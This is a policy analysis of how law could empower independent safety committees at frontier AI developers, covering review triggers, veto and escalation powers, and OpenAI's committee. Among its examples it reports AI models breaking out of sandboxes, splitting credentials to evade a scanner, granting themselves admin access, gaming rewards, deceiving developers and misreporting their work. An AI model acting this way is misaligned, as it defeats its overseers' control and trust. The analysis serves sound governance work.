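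OpenAI's experience with one internal model shows why this stage needs its own review. A small number of staff were using the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in one test, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment to post results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only to the company's internal chat. In another case, it split an access credential in two to get past a security scanner. OpenAI's usual tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then let some staff use the model again. A committee could have reviewed both the first deployment and the return to use, with much better evidence for the second review.

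The law covers internal use unevenly. According to Kwon and Casper, California and New York define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, so a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases the model outside the company. Both states also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban some deployments, but only once a model leaves the developer's custody. The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use".

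*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. That helps only where a statute leaves the word undefined. A committee law should define the word itself. The definition can't rely on a launch date, because staff may go from experimenting with a model to depending on it over several months. The law could instead require a review before anyone outside the research and testing teams uses the model, or before the model can change company code or start a training run.

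### What should trigger a review

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because the developer knows it in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse found that company safety frameworks called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown by a set multiple. The multiple was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. But a compute trigger misses changes in what a model can access. Connecting a model to the internet makes it much more dangerous and takes no extra training.

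Measured capability is closer to what the committee cares about, but developers can't measure it until they have built and tested a model. On 19 July, an internal OpenAI model used leftover key material to give itself an administrator's credential on the company's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model from the same family, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A committee that waited for that formal determination would have started its review 19 days after the incident.

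The third option is to review any material change from the last model the committee reviewed. OpenAI's governance framework already lists some changes as reasons to update its risk reports, including further training that materially changes capabilities, riskier connections to other systems, and serious incidents. This trigger covers new tools as well as new models. However, Kwon and Casper warn that a developer can call each small change immaterial while the changes add up. Suppose a model gets 5% better at a hacking test every week, and a 20% improvement triggers a review. Comparing each version with the previous week's would never trigger a review, but comparing it with the last reviewed version would trigger one in the fourth week, when the total improvement reaches about 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

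Material change should be the main trigger, with a capability threshold as a backstop for changes that management has wrongly called minor. The committee, not management, should decide what counts as material.

### How many reviews a year?

OpenAI's release decisions from August to mid-November 2026 give a rough idea of the committee's workload. The company delayed Astra's release, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6 Cyber (on 5 November, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page). Three decisions in three and a half months is a rate of about 10 a year.

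OpenAI also made four decisions about training and testing. After the Hugging Face incident, it had to decide when research models could use tools again and when to end a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The fourth decision was when to resume after the September incident. Counting the three releases, a material-change trigger would have produced seven reviews, a rate of about 24 a year.

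For compute, the number of reviews depends on how fast models grow:

reviews per year = log(yearly growth in effective compute) ÷ log(growth that triggers a review)

Hastings-Woodhouse cites forecasts that developers will be able to train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030. Counting from 2023, that is nearly fourfold growth each year. Better algorithms also increase effective compute, so the table assumes it grows tenfold a year.

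| Trigger | Estimated reviews a year |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows sixfold | 1 |
| Effective compute grows fourfold | 1 or 2 |
| Effective compute doubles | 3 |
| A model reaches a new capability threshold | Up to 3 |
| Every release decision | 10 |
| Every material change to a model, its tools or who can use it | 24 |

The capability figure comes from a single finding, about Astra. It could not stay that high for long, because OpenAI's framework has only six thresholds, two in each of three areas. If the law instead required a review of every model above a threshold, nearly every later release would need one.

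These estimates are rough, because three and a half months is a short period and OpenAI probably made smaller updates and internal deployments that it didn't announce. But three of the seven decisions were about resuming work after an incident, and without them the material-change figure falls to about 14.

If each review took a member three working days, 10 reviews a year would take 30 days and 24 would take 72. A part-time director could manage 30 days, but few people with another job could manage 72, which is well over a day a week.

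### Would the committee become management?

One objection to a wide scope is that the committee would end up running the company's research, slowly, and then have to judge the results of its own earlier choices. No committee could approve 141,006 test runs one by one. It would also be badly placed to make many of the decisions managers make during training. In February, for example, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Both decisions required detailed knowledge of the training process, and the February one had to be quick.

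In an emergency, staff should keep the power to stop a model immediately. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a model's activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and part-time directors can't convene that quickly. The committee could decide when the work resumes, because by then there is time to examine the evidence; after the September incident, it would have had 11 days.

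The committee also doesn't need to approve every training run or test. It could approve standing conditions, such as live monitoring and a test environment verified to be sealed, and let management proceed as long as management meets them. The committee would individually review the first internal deployment of a more capable model, each release or major update, any publication of weights and any restart after a serious incident. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further for a centralised government project, where a board of technical experts would approve the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions.

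The weakness of standing conditions is that the committee has to rely on staff to report breaches. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue in June, and Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. The law should therefore list events that staff must report to the committee even if they think an event is harmless, starting with any unauthorised access to the internet or to someone else's systems.

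Under this division of work, OpenAI's committee would have had five known reviews between August and mid-November, three for release decisions and two for restarts, one after each incident. That is about 17 reviews a year, or 51 days of work for each member, plus time for any internal deployments that OpenAI did not announce. This is still a heavy load for a part-time director, but about 20 of those days come from restarts, and a developer with fewer incidents would have fewer restarts to review.

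## Veto, delay and escalation

A law that lists the decisions a safety committee reviews must also specify what the committee can do when it objects. The law could let the committee veto a decision, let it impose a delay, require it to escalate its objection, or do some combination of these.

### The three powers

Management cannot override a veto, while a mandatory delay ends after a fixed period or once management meets a stated condition. Escalation is a duty to report an unresolved concern to a higher body, such as the full board or a regulator. It does not by itself stop a release, so the company could release the model before the regulator has finished reviewing the concern.

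For each power, the law must specify who has to act, what happens if nobody does, who can override the result and how long a stop lasts. The table gives workable rules for each power.

| | Veto | Mandatory delay | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Management asks for approval, and a majority of the committee must give it | Committee members give notice of a hold | The committee reports a serious concern that management has not resolved |
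| If nobody acts | The model stays unreleased | The release goes ahead | The person who raised the concern reports it directly |
| Who can override it | Nobody in the company | Nobody in the company, until the hold ends | Nobody can cancel the report, but the higher body decides what to do |
| How long a stop lasts | Until the committee approves | For example, 30 days or until a test is finished | No stop, unless the law adds one while the higher body decides |

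A legislator could also let a release go ahead unless the committee objects, rather than requiring the committee's approval. The difference matters whenever members are absent or divided. If the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee split over whether to release a model, it would be released under the first rule but not the second.

An approval rule also gives management a reason to hand over evidence early, because the company can't release the model until the committee approves it. If the release could instead go ahead unless the committee objected within ten days, management could deliver a 300-page report on the ninth day, leaving the committee little time to review it.

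### Why a board can take back a veto

The other directors could soon take a veto away from an ordinary board committee. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs a company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, which would include the power to refuse a release. But the committee has only the powers that a board resolution or the bylaws give it. A board that created a safety committee by resolution can generally pass another resolution to narrow the committee's powers, change its members or dissolve it.

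Suppose a board gives a veto to a safety committee made up of three of its nine directors, and the committee blocks a model. Within two days, the other six directors could vote to return release decisions to the full board and then approve the model. The directors, not management, would have overridden the committee, even if the chief executive had asked them to.

Bylaws are not much safer, since many boards can amend them. The charter offers more protection because shareholders must vote on most amendments. It can also give some directors more votes than others. On a board of nine, three committee members with three votes each on releases would hold nine of the 15 votes and could block a model together. But if one of them sided with the other six directors, the model would pass by nine votes to six.

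A charter protects the committee less at a company whose founders control most of the votes and sit on the board, because they could both propose and pass an amendment. Shareholders can also get around a veto without amending the charter, since section 141 usually lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director without giving a reason. Exceptions apply to boards with staggered terms and to directors elected by a separate class of shares, such as those chosen by Anthropic's trust.

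A developer might also promise a shareholder by contract that it will not release a model without the committee's consent. The Delaware Code lets companies make certain contracts with shareholders despite the board's general authority over the business. But the developer and the shareholder could later agree to drop the promise, and the public would have no say.

A lasting veto needs a statute, or at least a charter that the company's controllers cannot easily change. OpenAI's committee can halt releases under the terms of an agreement with California's attorney general, which protects that power better than a board resolution would. A statute should also allow members to be removed only for misconduct or incapacity, and keep a halt in force if a member leaves.

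Delaware law already recognises committees with the power to reject a deal. Section 144 covers transactions between a company and its controlling shareholder, who might pay too little or charge too much. The directors and the controlling shareholder are protected from certain lawsuits if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves the deal and the board has expressly authorised the committee to reject it. The company can also get this protection in other ways, such as a vote of disinterested shareholders.

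A legislature without the votes for a mandatory committee could copy this bargain, giving developers some protection from lawsuits only if an independent committee had been free to refuse the release. People harmed by a model would then lose part of their claim, and a developer that thought lawsuits unlikely might decline the offer.

### Research ethics boards

The clearest precedent for a veto created by law is in medical research. American researchers who want to experiment on people generally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the participants. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund.

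Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), officials at a university or hospital may refuse a study that the institutional review board has approved, but they may not approve a study that the board has not approved. The same rule applies to research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (eCFR, *Review by institution*).

The board can also stop a study after it has started. eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* lets it suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. It must give its reasons and promptly notify the researcher, the institution and the head of the federal agency concerned. Stopping a study therefore also escalates the problem to the agency, which doesn't have to wait for the institution to volunteer it.

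Much of the procedure would suit a safety committee. A study needs approval from a majority of the members present, so a tied vote is not enough. The board can demand changes before approving a study. If it refuses one, it must explain why in writing and let the researcher respond. It reviews riskier studies at least once a year. Its minutes must record the votes and summarise any dispute, so that federal officials can inspect them later.

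HHS requires a majority of members to attend, and Delaware's default rule for board committees is the same. Under these rules, three members of a five-person committee could meet and two of them could approve a model. A safety committee law should instead require approval by a majority of all members, which would be three of the five.

The boards are also less independent than the safety committee proposed here, because only one member has to be free of ties to the institution. Their job is narrower too, because under the regulation the risks they should consider exclude the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board reviewing a study of a dangerous virus would ask whether the volunteers were safe, but not whether someone might misuse the results. A safety committee would spend much of its time on that kind of misuse, where the possible victims are unknown and have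 not consented.

### The fictitious device

In 2008 and 2009, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested whether the boards used their power well. Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research* that the investigators had invented a medical device company and a device to help women heal after surgery. They forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, wrote a deliberately vague study plan, and sent it to three independent boards. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices.

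Two of the boards asked questions so detailed that the investigators could not answer them and withdrew. One board wanted to see the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. A member of the other board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board, which Medical Device Daily identified as Coast IRB, approved the study by seven votes to none after asking for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this without checking the FDA's online database, which would have shown no clearance.

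The investigators also set up a fake review board that had a mailbox instead of an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to trials involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. HHS registered the fake board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. At the time, three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications of this kind every month.

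The board that failed the test had a full legal veto and seven voting members, but it missed a false claim that someone could have checked in minutes. The investigators approached only three boards, and picked them partly because their paperwork looked less burdensome, so one failure does not show that a third of all boards would approve a dangerous study.

Researchers' ability to choose their reviewer also matters. Bart Stupak, a congressman involved in the investigation, wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping" for fast and cheap approval. A developer with a single safety committee could not do this directly, but it might try to move a model to a subsidiary with a more lenient committee, or resubmit the same model until the members gave in. The law should assign one committee to the whole corporate group and let management resubmit a rejected model only with new evidence or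 new safeguards.

### What a veto is worth

A veto helps only if the committee catches enough dangerous models to justify the safe ones it holds back by mistake. A simple formula makes the trade-off clearer:

value of a veto = p × d × (H − C) − (1 − p) × f × C

Here p is the chance that a model has a serious flaw when it reaches the committee, and d is the chance that the committee stops a flawed model. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it stops a sound one. H is the harm that a correct stop prevents, and C is the loss from any stop, including what users lose by waiting.

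In a hypothetical example, a model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm, and stopping a release costs $200 million. The committee stops half of the flawed models and wrongly stops 10% of the sound ones. Correct stops then save an average of $98 million per model reviewed (2% × 50% × $9.8 billion), while false alarms cost $19.6 million (98% × 10% × $200 million). The veto is therefore worth $78.4 million per model.

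If the committee catches only 5% of flawed models, the benefit falls to $9.8 million while false alarms cost as much as before, so the veto loses a net $9.8 million per model. With these numbers, the veto breaks even when the committee catches 10% of flawed models. This is also the rate at which it stops sound models, so vetoing 10% of models at random would break even too.

A shorter hold changes both the cost and the average benefit. Suppose it costs $40 million, but engineers find and repair the flaw in time in only 60% of cases, so a correct hold averts $6 billion of harm on average. The committee catches flaws and raises false alarms at the same rates as before.

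| Share of flawed models the committee stops | Value of a veto | Value of a brief hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$78.4 million | +$55.7 million |
| 10% | $0 | +$8.0 million |
| 5% | −$9.8 million | +$2.0 million |

A veto lets a good committee achieve more than a power to delay would, but it also lets a poor committee do more damage. A legislator who doubts that committees will be competent in their first few years could start them with a power to delay and add the veto later.

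The formula assumes that management would have released the model if the committee had not stopped it, that a correct veto averts all of the harm, and that stopping a flawed model costs the same as stopping a sound one. It also assumes that the committee's existence changes nothing else, although in practice engineers might take more or less care because they expect a review. Finally, it values deaths in dollars and treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain, smaller loss with the same expected value. Many people would reject that equivalence for a catastrophe.

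The result is also very sensitive to p, which nobody knows. If only one model in 500 had a serious flaw, even the committee that caught half of them would lose about $10 million per model. If the chance of a flaw were still 2% but the harm were $100 billion, the committee that caught 5% would be worth about $80 million per model. Someone who expects AI models to cause rare and moderate harm can reasonably oppose a veto that someone worried about catastrophes supports, even if they agree about how good the committee is.

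### Fear of using the power

A committee can fail to stop a flawed model because it misses the flaw, or because it sees the flaw and doesn't dare to act. If members recognise half of all serious flaws but are willing to use a veto in only one in ten of those cases, they stop 5% of flawed models. The veto then loses money, even though the members understand the evidence fairly well.

Committee members would understandably be reluctant to veto a release. A veto might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars and start a public fight with its chief executive, and if it prevented a disaster, nobody could prove that the members were right. A committee that can only approve or veto will therefore probably approve most releases that worry its members slightly.

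Research ethics boards can ask for changes to a study instead of rejecting it. In the GAO's test, two boards stopped a dangerous study largely by asking questions. A safety committee could similarly approve a model's release to 1,000 customers instead of the public, or approve it on the condition that the developer repairs its monitoring first.

The power to delay could also come in steps. Any one member might hold a release for three working days, and a majority might extend the hold to 30. After that, the committee would have to approve the model, approve it with conditions, or veto it and publish its reasons. A member with a half-formed worry could then delay a release for three days without persuading anyone that the model was dangerous. To prevent abuse, the law could allow each member only one such hold per model.

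On research ethics boards, a single experienced reviewer can approve a low-risk study or a small change to an existing one, but only the full board can refuse it. This saves time and stops one difficult person from blocking a study. A safety committee could let one member approve a small update or briefly delay a large release, but require a majority to approve or veto a new model.

### Taking a concern outside the company

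Escalation helps when the committee lacks the power to stop a model, or has it but cannot get management to fix the underlying problem. Section 10A(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, sets out a detailed escalation procedure. A company's outside auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred. If so, the auditor must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial.

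The auditor must report directly to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior management nor the board has put it right, and the failure is serious enough to justify an unfavourable audit report or the auditor's resignation. If the board gets this report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send the SEC its own report by Wednesday, even if it resigns.

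The table adapts the procedure to AI.

| Stage | Section 10A(b) | A version for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The auditor finds signs of an illegal act | An external evaluator or employee finds a serious safety problem, such as a breach of the developer's published framework |
| First report | To management and the audit committee, as soon as practicable | To management and the safety committee, within one working day |
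| No adequate response | The auditor reports to the full board | After five working days, the committee reports to the full board, and the affected release or training run stops |
| Notice to the regulator | The company notifies the SEC within one business day | The developer notifies the regulator within one working day |
| If the company stays silent | The auditor reports to the SEC within another business day | The committee reports to the regulator within another working day, or the evaluator does if the committee fails to |

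The AI version has a deadline at every stage because section 10A's strict timetable starts only when the auditor reports to the full board. Before that, the auditor and management could discuss a problem for months. Fixed deadlines would also have removed the decision about OpenAI's alert of 27 June from the on-call staff who let the test continue.

The trigger is harder to adapt because auditors look for illegal acts, and a dangerous model may not break any law. Breaches of the developer's own framework are easier to identify, but a vague framework is hard to breach. The trigger should therefore also cover the events that staff must report to the committee, such as unauthorised access to someone else's systems. The law would also have to name a regulator with the power to act on a technical report and staff who can understand it.

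Companies and auditors have rarely used section 10A. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted 29 reports between 1996, when the rule took effect, and May 2003. The SEC had brought enforcement actions against eight of the companies and was investigating ten others. It had closed the remaining 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction. The SEC still receives fewer than ten reports a year, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025).

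The accounting profession attributes the low count to boards usually acting once an auditor raises a problem, so few cases need to go further. If that is right, the low count is a sign that the threat of a report works well. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked the GAO for the figures, called them "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats.

The GAO's figures partly support Dingell. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, one for every four reports it received, and it could only act on the failures it discovered. An auditor who wants to keep a client can avoid reporting by deciding that an illegal act is immaterial or that management is dealing with it. The reporting rule in Britain's nuclear industry is simpler, since an operator that rejects its safety committee's advice must tell the regulator.

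Section 10A also makes reporting the safer choice for an auditor who is unsure whether to report. Nobody can bring a private action against an auditor over what it says in a report to the SEC, and an auditor who wilfully fails to report can face a civil penalty.

Safety committee members need similar protection. Section 141 of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, so a member who approved a model based on a competent evaluator's report would be fairly safe. A member who blocked a profitable release might also have a good defence, but shareholders could still sue, and even a weak lawsuit is unpleasant. The law should therefore bar private lawsuits over stops and reports made in good faith. It should give approvals the same protection, as long as the members read the evaluators' findings, because if it protected only stops, members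 could avoid all personal risk by blocking everything.

### Deadlock

The weakness of an approval rule is that a committee that never decides blocks a release just as a refusal would. Members might quarrel or fall ill, or a resignation might leave too few of them to vote. Management could welcome a vacancy if it hoped that a committee unable to act would persuade Congress to repeal the law.

It would be better to start the clock only when the committee has the documents it needs, and to send the decision to a regulator or a standby panel if the committee misses the deadline. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime. If the law listed the documents management had to provide, the committee could not delay indefinitely by calling them incomplete. Treating silence as approval after, say, 30 days would again reward management for delivering evidence late.

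Alternate members would prevent some of these problems. Delaware law lets a board name alternates for absent committee members. If it has not done so, the company's bylaws may let the members present unanimously appoint another director for that meeting. For a safety committee, every alternate should meet the same test of independence as the person they replace, because otherwise a decision could depend on who was absent.

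A committee and management can also deadlock when both have done their jobs but disagree. The law must then either let the committee's refusal stand or allow an appeal. An appeal to the full board would make the veto advisory, at least at companies where the chief executive dominates the board. An appeal to a regulator would keep the decision away from people who profit from the release and give the developer some remedy against an unreasonable committee. It would also bring the law closer to requiring government approval, though only for disputed models.

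### Emergency releases

Delaying a release can sometimes be dangerous. If criminals discover a way around a model's safeguards, the developer may need to release a corrected version within hours. Research ethics boards have an exception for similar emergencies. Researchers must normally get approval before changing a study, but they can act at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a participant.

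A safety committee law could let management release an urgent fix without approval if the fix only removes abilities or strengthens safeguards. Management would have to inform the committee within 24 hours, and the committee could then reverse the change or require a better one.

A new, more capable model is a harder case, even if it would help people defend themselves. A developer might argue, perhaps correctly, that hospitals need its new model immediately because it can find security holes that attackers are already using. But the same model might help attackers find more holes. The committee could meet within a day and approve access for a few hospitals and security firms while it reviewed the wider release.

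A rival's launch should not count as an emergency, even though it may cost the developer a lot of money, because management could claim such an emergency every few weeks. If a government believed the country needed a model before the committee had approved it, the law could let a named official authorise, in writing, a limited release for a fixed period. The government would be responsible for that release.

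## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

An agreement with California's attorney general lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. However, no public information connects the committee to OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model, which involved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

### Two earlier failures

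OpenAI and Microsoft used to run a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in May 2026 that GPT-4 did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful," according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. A safety committee law should therefore apply to a model's first release by anyone, so that a developer can't avoid review by letting a partner release the model first.

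The second failure involved OpenAI's own board. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned to the job five days later.

People still dispute what Altman told the directors. Helen Toner and another former director said in recorded testimony that they had raised concerns about safety processes (Courthouse News, *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Under cross-examination, he acknowledged hearing that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

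The jury sided with Altman in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew in 2023. The directors could fire the chief executive, which is more legal power than a safety committee would need, but they could not make the firing last.

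### From insiders to an independent chair

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders were Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. The Star's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) reported that the company's chief scientist and head of security were also members. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of products he was responsible for launching.

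SiliconANGLE (2024) reported concerns that a panel made up entirely of insiders would provide little or no independent oversight. Jan Leike, a safety researcher, had recently resigned from OpenAI, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind."

The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024)). Altman left the committee. The board gave the committee its authority through a written decision, which the board could generally have reversed.

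### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI's plan to restructure gave some leverage to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing it because a charity controlled the business. In September 2025 they warned that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices," according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

The attorneys general of California and Delaware dropped their opposition to the restructuring in October in return for commitments from OpenAI. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection, as Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) reports, and California signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring,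 matches each California term on the committee to a paragraph in Delaware's statement.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. Its chair must be a director of the foundation but not of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the board receives, along with anything else the board learns about AI safety. This access is valuable, but the chair could still miss a problem that management keeps from the board.

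The committee can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Management therefore can't overrule an objection by showing that a model passed its tests or by changing the thresholds.

The memorandum also promises a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That would be stronger than a power to halt. But the memorandum doesn't list the actions that need approval, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the relevant wording, so outsiders can't tell whether a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. The memorandum also doesn't set a quorum, a voting rule or a limit on how long a halt can last.

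The company's charter must also require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest," which they would usually have a duty to balance. The same rule covers the committee's decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called this rule the most important concession.

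This rule is less strict than it sounds. A director who wants an early release can't argue that it would raise the value of the shares, but she could argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, and a court would struggle to tell whether she believed them. The rule also may not cover decisions that executives make without involving the board or the committee, because it applies to directors.

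### Who can enforce them

The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, and neither the attorney general nor OpenAI can end it alone. But they are the only parties, so a customer or employee probably could not sue to enforce it. The memorandum also contains no schedule of fines.

The notice requirements are also weaker for the committee than for some other matters. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the foundation's special voting rights. A material change to the committee's authority requires only "advance notice", with no minimum period. The attorney general could argue that notice alone would not excuse removing the committee's power to halt releases, because OpenAI promised that the committee "will continue to have" it. A court would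 have to decide whether notice was enough.

The contract behind the approval right is easier to weaken. The foundation and the company could amend it together, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI would have to send a material amendment to the attorney general "promptly", which could be after the amendment had taken effect.

California can hire experts at the foundation's expense only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, so it could not do so in a dispute over whether the committee should have stopped a model. OpenAI also agreed to regular meetings with the attorney general's office, but these involve senior company staff and the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, not the safety committee. A better agreement would have required the safety committee's chair to attend without management present.

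### Its place in the Preparedness Framework

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or his designee decides on releases. This is compatible with the memorandum, because the committee can still stop a model that the chief executive has approved.

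The framework dates from April 2025, before the agreements, and Not For Private Gain notes that the framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In its post of November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body. OpenAI could clarify this by stating whether the committee's approval right covers every release.

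The committee also had little written guidance for the most dangerous models. The 2025 framework left the safeguards for "Critical" models to a later update, which was supposed to come before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not updated the framework and was improvising its safeguards. If so, the committee had to judge the safeguards without an agreed standard.

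### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. In a passage quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which also held up the model. He added that nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported his testimony about the formal delays.

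Kolter was under oath and gave a specific number, but he was defending his own committee's work in a trial where OpenAI was a defendant. The quoted testimony doesn't identify the models, the dates or the length of the delays. "Requested" is also weaker than "required". If management readily agreed both times, the requests don't show whether the committee could delay a release that management wanted to go ahead with.

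Informal delays may reveal more about the committee's influence than formal ones. If the company waits for the committee's final review, members can slow a release by asking for data, without accusing anyone of building a dangerous model.

Kolter's testimony predates the events of the summer and autumn, so the two delays he described can't include the decisions about Astra. The table shows what is publicly known about the committee's role in each main event.

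| Event | Public explanation | Committee's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays before 12 May 2026 | Kolter's testimony | Formally requested both |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's statement | Oversees the company's investigation |
| Two-week training pause in August | OpenAI's decision | None stated |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra in September | OpenAI's decision | Reportedly had the final say, but no decision is public |
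| Halt to training and testing in September | OpenAI's decision | None stated |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI and its head of safety systems | None stated |

The claim that the committee has the final say comes from InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026). If it is correct, the committee either approved Astra's release or chose not to stop it. Its members may have had good reasons, since OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and began with selected customers, but outsiders can't examine those reasons. InternetUA also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his views.

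Weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some cases it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute's report suggests questions the committee should have asked before the release. It does not prove that the committee made a mistake, because the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation.

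### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stops at every obstacle is safer but less useful. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models but was more likely to exceed its instructions.

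It was also more prone to deception than previous models, according to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to supervise, because its user may not learn that anything went wrong. OpenAI planned to use the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make such decisions, because its competitors may be less careful and it may be less careful itself next time.

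Neither account mentions the committee. Management may have dropped the model on its own initiative, before the committee had a view. It may have expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee's power affected the decision without being used. Or the committee may have insisted on dropping the model, and the company announced the decision as its own.

There is no public record of the committee forcing OpenAI to abandon a release that management wanted, or ordering either of the 2026 training pauses. It may still have played a part, since the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to announce the committee's decisions.

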